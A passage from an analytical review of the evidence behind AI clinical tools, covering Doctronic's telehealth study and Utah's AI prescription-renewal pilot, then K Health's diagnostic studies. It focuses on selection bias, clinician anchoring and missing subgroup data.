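The only demographic information the paper reports is a median age of 39, a range of 18 to 88, and that 57% of patients were women and 42% men. It does not report agreement by sex or age group, either in the main text or in the appendices, which contain four pairs of example notes, GPT-4's instructions and a list of diagnoses. It also states that the researchers ran no formal hypothesis tests. They may have looked at subgroups without publishing the figures, but the paper presents no evidence for its claim about demographic subgroups.

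The paper's only breakdown is by case complexity. GPT-4 scored the similarity of the two notes from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.1 for both simple and moderate cases and 6.4 for complex ones. That is mildly reassuring, but only 3% of the visits, or about 15, counted as complex, and GPT-4 also assigned the complexity ratings.

The paper does not report patients' race, ethnicity, income, insurance or where in the country they lived. These details would be hard to add now because the researchers removed all identifying information and kept no link to the original records. Repeating the study with better records would not take long, though, since the company collected all 500 visits within a week.

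Even the figures on health are hard to interpret. According to the patient table, 53% had two or more chronic conditions, which seems high for a group with a median age of 39. GPT-4 was instructed to note whether a patient had one or more additional conditions, either chronic or acute. If the 53% came from that question, it overstates chronic illness in the cohort.

Because the visits were consecutive, the researchers could not pick out the cases their AI had handled well, so the complaints are probably close to what the service saw that week. The 57% share of women is also about what we would expect from the national telehealth figures.

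But consecutive sampling does not correct for patients' own choices. In 2025 Doctronic offered a free, anonymous chat, followed by an optional video visit for $39. If the study's patients came by this route, they had all finished the chat and chosen to pay for a doctor. Anyone who gave up on the chat, was satisfied by it or could not afford $39 would be missing. The researchers also excluded incomplete transcripts and did not report how many. An incomplete transcript may well come from someone who struggled to type or to understand the questions, and the AI probably serves such people worst. The visits also came from a single week in early March, when influenza is common but hay fever and heatstroke are not.

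Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from English-language urgent care in the US and may not apply to people who don't speak English or to settings other than telehealth. This caveat is sensible, but it is in tension with their conclusion, which presents such systems as a way to "address the global shortage of medical providers".

### Clinicians who had already read the AI's answer

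Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The clinicians in the study had the AI's note before they met the patient, so some may have accepted a diagnosis they would not have reached alone. Hayat and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the note.

The four published examples suggest that clinicians relied quite heavily on the AI's note. All four wrote "see intake" for the patient's history, apparently meaning that note, and then added details of their own. For a woman with oral thrush, the clinician prescribed the drug the AI suggested, in almost the same words. The dose is common, so the clinician might have chosen it anyway. In the sore throat case, the plan section of the clinician's note records only that the clinician went over the intake's plan with the patient, who agreed to it. Because this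 section refers back to the AI's plan, GPT-4 could hardly find a conflict between the two.

Hayat and colleagues also compared the wording of each pair of notes and found that the two shared fewer than 9% of their words on average. This rules out wholesale copying, but it is weak evidence of independent judgement, because a clinician who writes "see intake" and adopts the AI's diagnosis will also produce a note that shares few words with the AI's.

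The possible effect on the headline figure is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which clinicians would have agreed with the AI without seeing its note, and let $d$ be the share of the remaining cases in which reading the note brings them round to the AI's answer. Then

$$\text{measured agreement} = a + d(1 - a)$$

If anchoring had no effect, independent agreement was the same as the measured 81%. If the note changed the clinician's mind in a quarter of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, independent agreement was about 75%, and if it did so in half of them, 62%. The study had no clinicians working without the note, so it can't show which figure is right.

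Anchoring can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose that, without seeing the AI's note, clinicians would agree with the AI for 75% of patients in group A and 60% in group B. If seeing the note leads them to defer to the AI in a fifth of the remaining cases in group A and half of those in group B, measured agreement is 80% in both. Clinicians might defer more when a patient has a complicated history or speaks English as a second language, because a short video call then adds less to what the AI has already collected. But a clinician who sees that a patient's typed answers make little sense may instead ignore the note, and agreement for that group would then be low because the AI was working from poor information.

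Other features of the study lower measured agreement. Clinicians could ask their own questions, and sometimes got information the AI had not collected, as with the daughter's strep throat. The vague diagnoses that GPT-4 failed to match also lowered the figure. Measured agreement could therefore be too high or too low overall, although anchoring most undermines the clinician's note as an independent standard. A fairly easy remedy would be to withhold the AI's note from a random half of clinicians and compare agreement between the two halves, separately for each patient group.

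### From urgent care to repeat prescriptions

Utah law lets a state office waive particular rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. Doctronic signed a 12-month contract for such a waiver in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The state announced the programme in January 2026 (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026), although Fortune (2026) reported that it had begun in December 2025.

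The company's proposal, which is part of the contract, cites the 81% and 99.2% figures as evidence that Doctronic makes clinical decisions comparable to those of human providers. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the same data convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. The proposal's summary of the study leaves out the anchoring problem, though the company attached the full paper. The state did not accept the study as sufficient, and the contract requires a new test in Utah, supervised by physicians at first.

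| | The 2025 study | The Utah programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | US adults seeking urgent care by telehealth, half of them 39 or younger | Utah residents with an existing prescription for one of about 190 drugs |
| Typical problems | Sinusitis, influenza, bronchitis | High blood pressure, diabetes, depression |
| The AI's task | Suggest a diagnosis and a plan | Decide whether the patient should continue the same drug at the same dose |
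| Information available | The patient's typed answers | Typed answers, a photograph of the label and pharmacy records |
| The clinician's part | Sees every patient by video | Reviews every recommendation at first, and later only a sample |

The two groups of patients have few complaints in common. An appendix to the study lists every main diagnosis that the AI recorded more than once. By a rough count, at least 140 of the 500 visits were for colds, influenza, sinusitis, bronchitis, sore throats and similar infections. Nine were for high blood pressure and five for an underactive thyroid. Neither diabetes nor high cholesterol appears in the appendix, but the original Utah formulary (the list of drugs the AI may renew) had eight drugs for diabetes alone. Some of the study's patients must have had these conditions, but their visits were mainly for something else.

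The task is also different. Diagnosing a sore throat depends mostly on what the patient can report today. Whether someone should stay on a drug often depends on what has changed since a doctor prescribed it, such as kidney function or blood pressure, and the patient may not know about those changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) itself wrote in a memo of 6 May that a patient's past records are most informative in chronic disease, and that the risks of an AI renewal are therefore not equivalent to those of an emergency prescription.

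The AI won't necessarily do worse at renewals, which are easier in some ways because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has presumably tolerated it. But 99.2% agreement on plans for urgent-care complaints is very indirect evidence about whether the AI will notice that someone should stop taking metformin, a diabetes drug that is riskier when the kidneys are failing. Reweighting the study's results to count patients with diabetes more heavily wouldn't help much either, because hardly any patients in the study sought care for diabetes.

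### Who can get through the entry checks

To renew a prescription, a patient creates an account on a website and verifies their identity through an outside company, likely CLEAR or ID.me. Such checks usually require a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI compares the name on it with the verified identity. It then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent laboratory tests and how well the drug is working. The account and identity check are free, but the technology website techdatorom reports a charge of $4 for each renewal.

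The service costs $4 and doesn't require insurance, so it may reach some uninsured people, who use ordinary telehealth much less than insured people do. The identity and label checks probably matter more than the price. If the AI can't match the name or read the label, it tells the patient it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. This could affect people whose names have changed, who have no current identity document or who threw the bottle away. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) warns that the process may exclude "low-tech patients". The formulary includes two drugs for dementia, and few people who take them are likely to complete these steps without a relative's help.

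The contract's performance benchmarks measure the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. They do not count people who fail the checks, such as patients who get stuck uploading an identity document.

### The first five months

Under the contract, a physician must approve each of the AI's renewals for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. In May 2026, when the state released results for the first five months, the programme was still in its first phase.

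TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. When the AI recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information. When it passed a case on, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered the AI overly cautious in the remaining 31%. By these figures, the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of all requests.

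Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the approval rate, since nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The result does show that physicians often disagree about borderline cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the state's medical board similarly state that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another.

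These results are better evidence for the programme than the 2025 study because they concern the right task and the right state, but they share some of that study's weaknesses. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement is little protection against an error caused by a new kidney problem that the patient forgot to mention or never knew about. As in the original study, the reviewer has the AI's answer before reaching a judgement.

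The published figures are also overall averages. In a status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it and Doctronic had agreed to focus on core safety measures first. Data on economic and public health outcomes, "including effects across specific patient populations", would come later. Starting with safety is reasonable for a small programme, but safety can also vary between patient populations. An 80-year-old on seven drugs is probably at much greater risk from a bad renewal than a 30-year-old on one.

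In its May memo, the office gives "an unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason nobody can yet say with confidence how safe and effective AI renewals are in a real-world population. Repeat use may make this bias worse. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the results count requests rather than people, a fairly small number of enthusiastic users could account for a large share of the results.

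The 2025 study also provides no evidence for use of the service in languages other than English. People had told the office that multilingual support was one of the benefits. This feedback was anecdotal, but it suggests that some patients use the service in other languages.

The state has since required separate evidence for different kinds of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme could previously move to its second phase once physicians had reviewed 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now needs 250 of its own. This is a clear improvement, because good results for allergy tablets would otherwise have counted towards relaxing the supervision of blood thinners. The same reasoning applies to patients, since the rule would still be satisfied if the first 250 prescriptions in a group went almost entirely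 to people in their thirties who live in Salt Lake City.

### The medical board's objection and the case for access

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also wrote that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because someone who keeps refilling without assessment may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised a similar objection in May.

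The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI could not start new drugs or renew controlled substances, and that the state could cancel the programme at any time. It also invited the board to review the data, including agreement rates and how often the AI passed cases to a physician.

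This reply is fairly convincing for the first phase but much less so for the later ones, in which the AI sends renewals to pharmacies without prior approval. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose that step until, among other conditions, independently validated evidence shows the system is safe, effective and equitable. Agreement rates alone could not show that it is equitable unless someone calculated them separately for different groups of patients.

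The main argument for the programme is access. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that some rural counties have no providers at all. The office's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. For these people, the realistic alternative to an AI renewal may be a gap in treatment, which can be dangerous. The memo cites research associating around 125,000 US deaths a year with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

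The office also points out that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board implies in its letter. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. Holding the AI to a standard that clinics don't meet could leave some patients worse off. This is a strong point, although the office concedes in the memo that a pharmacist or clinician who talks to the patient in person can notice things that don't come through in a text chat.

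The disagreement is sharpest over people who have no regular doctor. They have the most to gain from the service if they already have a prescription to renew, but renewal is also riskiest for them, because nobody else is checking their blood tests and there may be no recent record for the AI to consult. The office considered requiring access to a patient's health record, or a free telehealth visit, before renewal. It recommended encouraging these steps instead, partly because a strict rule could shut out rural residents and people without a doctor. That may well be the right decision, but it depends on how the AI performs for those patients, and neither the 2025 study nor the five-month results include separate figures for them.

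The programme has changed in response to criticism. The state removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the sedative butalbital from the formulary, and in its May memo it proposed extra screening questions and physician visits for patients on blood thinners. A working group from the medical board now meets regularly with the office. The contract's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the state.

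The office has also started an independent evaluation of the data Doctronic reports. Checking the company's agreement rates would be useful, but it would not show whether the results hold for the patients the programme is supposed to help. For that, the evaluators would need to report results by age, number of medicines, language, rural residence and whether the patient has a regular doctor. The contract lists none of these breakdowns, but it requires Doctronic's monthly reports to include any other relevant information the office requests.

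## K Health: a national online clinic and Cedars-Sinai Connect

K Health, a New York company, makes an AI that interviews patients by text before they see a clinician. Its researchers have published more about their patients, including race, than Doctronic's have, and in one study they compared the AI's results across racial groups. That 2023 study covers more than 100,000 visits to a national online clinic. A 2025 study covers 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic that K Health set up with a Los Angeles hospital system. Each analysis includes only a minority of the people it could have included.

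### The national clinic in 2022 and 2023

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) analysed 102,059 visits between October 2022 and January 2023 to a practice operating in 48 states. Patients typed a complaint, answered about 25 questions in five minutes and saw a list of possible conditions. Those who chose to continue had a text or video visit with a clinician, who had the AI's summary and its list of up to five diagnoses. The researchers counted the AI and the clinician as agreeing if the clinician's final diagnosis was anywhere on that list.

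Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits, and the AI's first choice in 60.9%. K Health has since retrained its models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Agreement also varied widely by diagnosis. It was 98.9% for bladder infections but 42.4% for dermatitis, 32.9% for asthma and 20.8% for unspecified abdominal pain. Bladder infections made up a fifth of all visits, and without them overall agreement would have been about 81%. Kueper (2023), in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, an editorial on the study, looked at 71 less common diagnoses that together accounted for 28% of visits. For 31 of them, the AI's list included the clinician's diagnosis less than 75% of the time, and the AI never suggested 12 of them.

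Women made 75.6% of the visits. The median age was 34, and at least half of the patients reported no long-term condition. In 60.8% of visits the patient was White, in 8.8% Black and in 8.0% Hispanic, while 13.8% of patients declined to answer. Zeltzer and colleagues wrote that these patients mirrored those typically seen in primary care and that the cases were representative of digital clinic users nationally. These are two different populations, and the claim about primary care looks wrong, because an ordinary family practice has many more old people with several illnesses. The claim about digital clinics is more plausible, although women make up only about three-fifths of telehealth users in national figures. To support that claim, the researchers cited a study of patients choosing between telemedicine and office visits with the same primary care clinicians, a rather different setting from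 an online clinic that patients find through an app.

In those four months, 586,819 people started the AI's interview, but the study analyzed only 102,059 visits. Of those who started, 96,114 gave up partway and another 372,910 finished, saw their list of conditions and did not go on to a clinician. The researchers then removed 9,946 visits in which the clinician recorded only a symptom, a vague condition or an administrative task, and 5,790 in which the clinician recorded more than one diagnosis. Removing visits with several diagnoses probably excluded some of the more complicated patients. Even if the AI had failed in all the removed visits, agreement would still have been 73%. The roughly 469,000 people who never reached a clinician are a larger omission, and Kueper points out that the study reports no demographic characteristics for them.

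Some of them presumably got what they wanted from the free list. Others may have stopped at the price. *Characteristics and Symptoms of App Users Seeking COVID-19–Related Digital Health Information*, an earlier paper on the same app, reports that the symptom checker was free but that consulting a physician required a fee or a suitable health plan. Some evidence suggests that people who use only the free part are different. *A patient like me* (Koren, Souroujon and colleagues, 2019) describes the app's first eight months, when it mainly served members of Maccabi, a large Israeli health fund. Men were 51% of users, and the most common complaints were headache, back pain, abdominal pain, chest pain and rash. In the American visits, men were 24%, and the leading complaints were burning urination, cough and sore throat. The country and year also differ, so the step from free chat to visit can't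 explain the whole difference. But people plausibly go on to a clinician mostly when they expect a quick prescription, and the AI did best on that kind of problem.

### Agreement by sex, race and age

Zeltzer and colleagues compared agreement rates between patient groups with and without adjustment. The adjusted comparison was between patients whose clinicians had recorded the same diagnosis, and it also controlled for the other characteristics in the table.

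| Difference in agreement, in percentage points | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | −9.2 | +0.3 |
| Black patients compared with White | −3 | −1 |
| Hispanic patients compared with White | −3 | −1 |
| Patients aged 40 and over compared with 18–29 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The gap for men therefore came from case mix. Women more often had bladder infections and similar complaints, for which the AI's list nearly always contained the clinician's answer. The gaps for Black and Hispanic patients shrank to about a point, though both remained statistically significant.

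The adjusted figures are better for judging whether the AI does equally well for a man and a woman with the same illness. The unadjusted rate is more relevant to a man deciding whether to rely on the app, and it works out to about 77% for men and 86% for women. If half of the patients were men, and each sex had the same mix of complaints as at this clinic, overall agreement would be about 82% instead of 84.2%.

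The nearly equal adjusted rates are evidence against one kind of failure, a large average difference in how often clinicians accepted the AI's list. The cohort included about 9,000 visits by Black patients and 8,000 by Hispanic patients, so such a difference would have been obvious.

It is much weaker evidence that the AI was equally correct for everyone. Mistakes that the clinician and the AI share still count as agreement, and the adjustment makes this worse because it compares a patient whose serious illness both mistook for an infection with people who really had one. An average across all diagnoses can also hide a gap confined to a few. For instance, a large difference between Black and White patients with rashes would barely change an average made up mostly of urinary and respiratory infections. The researchers compared only sex, race or ethnicity, and age. They did not report agreement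 by language, income or insurance, which probably have more to do with whether a patient can explain a symptom in a typed interview or pay for the visit that follows.

### A blinded check on 220 visits

The clinicians had seen the AI's list before making their diagnoses, so it may have anchored them, as in Doctronic's study. Zeltzer and colleagues did more to address this than Doctronic did, by having three other clinicians independently review 220 of the visits. Each reviewer picked the most probable diagnosis based on the AI's interview with the patient, without seeing the AI's list or the treating clinician's diagnosis or conversation with the patient.

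The reviewers' choices were on the AI's list 85.7% of the time on average, about as often as the treating clinicians' diagnoses. That suggests the treating clinicians were not just following the list. All three reviewers agreed in 128 cases, and their diagnosis was always on the AI's list. It was the AI's first choice in 97 of these cases and the treating clinician's diagnosis in 95. In another 73 cases, only two reviewers agreed. Their diagnosis was also always on the list, but it was the AI's first choice in only 32 cases and the treating clinician's diagnosis in 42.

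These results also show that a single clinician's diagnosis is an unreliable reference standard. The treating clinician had recorded a different diagnosis in a quarter of the cases where all three independent reviewers agreed. The treating clinician will sometimes have been right, having learned something in the visit that did not come up in the interview.

The reviewers were not fully independent of the AI, because they worked entirely from its interview. If a patient misunderstood a question, or the AI never asked the important one, the reviewers had the same faulty information as the AI. This is most likely to affect patients with limited English or poor reading skills. The check was also too small to support conclusions about race. The researchers chose the 220 cases to match the mix of the full cohort, so only about 19 would have involved Black patients and 18 Hispanic patients.

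### From 1,023 visits to 461 at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai Connect opened in 2023. According to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), it is meant to expand virtual care for patients in California. The interview is much like the one at the national clinic, but the AI also draws on the patient's hospital record, and it recommends prescriptions, tests and referrals as well as diagnoses. The physician then sees the patient by video.

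*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, April 2025) compared the AI's recommendations with the physicians' decisions. K Health funded the study, and its employees extracted data and helped conduct the case review, while researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. The study began with every visit by an adult with acute symptoms between 12 June and 14 July 2024.

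| Rule for staying in the study | Visits removed | Visits left |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with acute symptoms | | 1,023 |
| Respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms | 290 | 733 |
| Complete records | 94 | 639 |
| The AI gave recommendations | 133 | 506 |
| A physician managed the visit | 45 | 461 |

**Symptoms.** The researchers decided in advance to include only symptoms on which the 2023 study had found the AI accurate. That is a sensible way to choose where to use a tool first, but the results don't estimate the AI's accuracy across urgent care as a whole. In 2023, agreement was 49.3% for rashes and 44.0% for itchy skin, and such complaints were presumably among the 290 visits removed. Still, the rule favored the AI less than it may seem, because respiratory complaints made up 65% of the final cohort, and in 2023 the AI's first diagnosis had matched the clinician's for only 51%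 of coughs and 39% of sore throats. The rule probably also raised the share of women, because it kept vaginal symptoms and urinary symptoms, which are much more common in women, while dropping complaints that affect both sexes.

Of the 94 visits removed for incomplete records, 42 had no interview data and 36 had no video recording. Most of the rest had partial data because of errors in the app. Faults like these may affect patients more or less at random, but in the UC Davis study of video visits, calls failed more often for older patients and Black patients. With only 94 visits removed, the effect on the mix of patients is probably small.

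The AI estimates the probability that a patient needs an emergency department. When the estimate falls in an intermediate range, the AI suggests that the physician consider an emergency referral and withholds all its other recommendations. The researchers call these "low confidence" cases, although the doubt is about urgency and not necessarily the diagnosis. They excluded 133 such visits, or 21% of those with complete records.

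This exclusion is the most likely to matter, because people who might or might not need an emergency department are likely to be older, have several long-term illnesses or have a worrying symptom such as breathlessness. Similarly, the test for bacterial infection looked so accurate in the hospital study because the study had no borderline patients.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. An AI that withholds full advice when it is unsure is safer than one that always answers, every patient saw a physician anyway, and it is useful to study the advice that physicians could actually see. But the physicians also had to make decisions in the 133 excluded visits, and nobody rated those decisions. If the AI's failure to give full advice counted as less than optimal every time, its headline figure would fall from 77% to about 60%. That is too harsh, since "consider the emergency department" must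 sometimes have been the best advice available, but it gives an idea of how much the exclusion could affect the result.

Withholding advice can also hide a difference between groups. In a hypothetical clinic, suppose the AI gives advice in 85% of visits by group A but only 65% of visits by group B, because more people in group B arrive late in an illness. If 77% of the advice is optimal in both groups, a study like this one would find no gap. But the AI would give optimal advice in 65% of all visits by group A and 50% of all visits by group B. The published article does not give the rate of withheld advice by race, age or sex.

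Clinicians other than physicians, such as nurse practitioners, managed the last 45 visits. This probably changed the patient mix very little if patients saw whoever was on duty, and somewhat more if the clinic sent simpler cases to these staff.

The study analysed 461 of the initial 1,023 visits (45%), and the article's demographic table covers only those 461. The same table for all 1,023 would show whether the exclusions changed the demographic mix. It should be easy to produce, since all patients enter demographic details when they first use the app.

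### The cohort beside Los Angeles and California

Patients in the Cedars-Sinai cohort had a mean age of 45.3 and an average of 2.1 chronic conditions. Nearly 45% had a record of anxiety or depression, and 22% had high blood pressure. Patients at the national clinic had a mean age of 36.2 and reported an average of 0.5 chronic conditions. Part of the difference in conditions may arise because Cedars-Sinai used hospital records, while the national clinic relied on what patients said. But an online clinic attached to a hospital probably does attract older and sicker people than a stand-alone app, even when both use the same company's AI.

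The table compares the two cohorts with rounded figures from the 2020 census.

| | National clinic | Cedars-Sinai cohort | Los Angeles County | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 75.6% | 69.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 8.0% | 16.7% | 48% | 39% |
| White | 60.8% | 59.4% | 26% (non-Hispanic) | 35% (non-Hispanic) |
| Black | 8.8% | 11.9% | 8% | 6% |
| Asian | 3.1% | 11.1% | 15% | 15% |

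Compared with either the county or the state, the cohort has far too many women and far too few Hispanic patients, and it somewhat over-represents Black patients. The county is the right comparison for claims about people who live around the hospital, and the state for the clinic's stated aim of serving patients in California.

Missing data can't explain the shortage of Hispanic patients. Ethnicity was unknown for 8.7% of the cohort, and even if all of these patients were Hispanic, the total would be about 25%. The census figures include children, who are more often Hispanic than adults, so the gap among adults is a little smaller than the table shows. The figures for White patients are harder to compare because Cedars-Sinai recorded race and ethnicity separately, and some of its White patients are also Hispanic. At least 34% of the cohort was White and not Hispanic.

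Neither comparison shows why Hispanic patients are missing. The hospital's existing patients may already differ from the county's population, fewer Hispanic patients may use the app, or the exclusions may have removed more of them. Language could also be a factor. According to a headline on K Health's *Press & Research* page, Cedars-Sinai's virtual care for Spanish speakers launched in April 2024, two months before the study began. But the article does not report patients' language, so it isn't clear whether any of the 461 visits were in Spanish.

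The cohort could still resemble the clinic's own users closely, which the census comparison does not test.

### How reviewers rated the AI and the physicians

Zeltzer and colleagues counted a visit as concordant only if the AI and the physician agreed on the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and any referral. The AI and the physician agreed on all of these in 262 visits, or 56.8%. This figure is hardly comparable with Doctronic's 99.2% for treatment plans, because GPT-4 accepted Doctronic's plans as long as they were broadly compatible.

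The main result was the quality of the decisions rather than how often they agreed. Experienced physicians rated both sets of decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They reviewed all 199 visits with a disagreement and a random 85 of the other 262, which the researchers weighted to represent all 262.

| | AI | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
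| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Rated better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The AI and the physician had equal ratings in the remaining 67.9% of visits. Chance could explain the difference in potentially harmful decisions, but not the AI's 10-point lead in optimal ratings. That lead was concentrated in urinary complaints, where reviewers preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. The AI had no lead for vaginal symptoms.

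Judging quality directly is clearly better than counting agreement because it allows for the physician being wrong. But the reviewers knew which decisions came from the AI, and they read transcripts without seeing the video. They also judged partly by adherence to guidelines, which an AI with built-in guideline-based rules should be good at. More than half of the disagreements needed a third reviewer, so the right answer was often debatable. The researchers had no follow-up data, so they couldn't tell whether patients did better or worse under either plan. Physicians at the time had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, so it isn't clear how many read it.

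The reviewers' reasons suggest which patients the AI might serve badly. Physicians did better than the AI when a patient's story changed between the typed interview and the video call, for example about whether they were short of breath, and when the problem was visible on camera. They also avoided some needless trips to the emergency department. In one case the AI missed the significance of heart failure in a patient with a cough at night and trouble breathing when lying down. Physicians would have more chances to outperform the AI with patients who struggle with a typed interview or have a serious illness behind a common symptom, so a cohort with few such patients makes the AI look better.

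The researchers acknowledge that the findings are limited by the use of one centre, a mostly female cohort and a narrow set of symptoms, and that "the small sample size limits the ability to evaluate for potential algorithmic bias". With 55 Black patients in the cohort, an estimate of how often the AI's advice was optimal for them would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A difference between Black and White patients would have to exceed roughly 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. I roughly estimate that about six months of visits at the same rate would lower that threshold to 5 points. Reviewing all those visits would take a lot of time, at about 20 minutes a case, but the researchers could review every visit by patients from the smaller groups and only a sample of the rest.

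### Training and testing on the same kind of patient

The AI in the Cedars-Sinai study was trained on the records of a large American telehealth clinic, with added rules based on guidelines and medical knowledge. Koren and colleagues had trained K Health's original system on the Maccabi fund's records, noting that its training data came only from people who sought care. Telehealth records narrow this group further, to people who sought care online and completed a visit.

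This is mostly good for the clinic itself. A model that diagnoses young women with urinary symptoms online is probably best trained on many records from similar online patients. Zeltzer and colleagues tested this in the 2023 study, in which K Health retrained its model for six genitourinary conditions in women on data from its own clinic. Agreement rose from 96.6% to 98.0%, and for bacterial vaginosis from 78.6% to 95.2%.

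The retraining also shows how an AI and its reference standard can change together. Clinicians diagnosed bacterial vaginosis in 7.7% of the visits for these six conditions before the retraining and in 14.7% afterwards. The researchers explain that the retrained model used a narrower definition of vulvovaginitis, which had previously covered all vaginal conditions. Clinicians probably started to choose the more specific diagnosis because the AI now offered it, although the patients may also have changed. The new mix of diagnoses accounts for about 0.4 points of the 1.4-point improvement. Either way, higher agreement after retraining doesn't prove that more patients got the right diagnosis.

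A diagnostic model can misjudge risk in a new population because it learns how common each illness is as well as what it looks like. Suppose that one in 200 patients with a cough at an online clinic has heart failure, and that a certain symptom is ten times as common in those patients as in the others. A patient with that symptom has about a 5% chance of heart failure. In an older population where one in 20 coughing patients has heart failure, the same symptom means a chance of about 34%, but a model that had learned the clinic's rate would still estimate about 5%. Giving the model the patient's age and medical history helps, but only if its training data included enough old and sick patients.

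Testing the model on more telehealth patients will not reveal this error, because the patients who would expose it are missing from the test data for the same reason they were missing from the training data.

The Cedars-Sinai study is a partial exception. Its patients were older than those at the national clinic and had more recorded illness, and its reviewers did not assume the treating physician's diagnosis was correct. The AI did well there, which is reasonable evidence that its performance carries over from one online clinic to another, but little evidence about how it would perform for people who don't use online clinics.

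### The company's claims and its newer products

K Health (2025) wrote in a blog post that the Cedars-Sinai result showed its AI "outperformed human doctors". It noted that the conditions in the study account for over 100 million primary care visits a year, and that tens of millions of Americans lack access to primary care. Those visits involve the same complaints as the study, but many must be by people who are older, frailer or less able to use an app than the 461 in the cohort, and the AI would withhold its advice from some of them. K Health also wrote that the doctors and the AI agreed 68% of the time, but that is the share of visits in which the two got equal ratings. They fully agreed in 56.8% of visits.

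K Health's more recent evaluations concern a different product, a chatbot called PatientGPT. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Hartford HealthCare, a Connecticut health system that owns a stake in K Health, was launching the chatbot for its established patients. PatientGPT answers general medical questions, and when patients describe symptoms, it asks them questions and directs them to suitable care. Hartford told Fierce Healthcare that PatientGPT does not diagnose (*Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT, new AI tool*), so results from the earlier diagnostic models don't automatically apply to it.

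In tests designed to provoke mistakes, PatientGPT failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, sometimes by underestimating urgent symptoms. As one physician told Palmer, such a rate is normal for these tests but hard to interpret, because Hartford's researchers did not specify the scenarios. A pilot of 400 real conversations then found no apparent safety problems. Even so, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.75%. In Hartford's early testing, only about a third of users asked about their own symptoms. If that was true of the pilot, the failure rate for those conversations could be as high as a little over 2%. A group that made up a tenth of the patients would have had only about 13 such conversations, and its failure rate could be as high as around 20%.

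Hartford also plans a version for people who are not yet its patients. Their medical records could be much sparser, so the chatbot would have less information than it had in the pilot.

The gap between the patients studied and the patients to be served is widest in Florida. *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) reported on 3 December that Tampa General Hospital will launch a virtual primary care service with K Health's AI in early 2027. Nearly 7 million Floridians live in areas with a shortage of primary care, and the hospital hopes to reach communities with limited access. K Health's chief executive cited peer-reviewed validation as one reason that academic hospitals choose the company. Both peer-reviewed studies of its diagnostic AI covered short-term complaints in patients who had already found an online clinic. Tampa General's service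 will also offer follow-up appointments to people who have just left hospital, and they are likely to be much sicker than the patients in either study.

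## Google's AMIE: a Boston clinic and a national trial in virtual care

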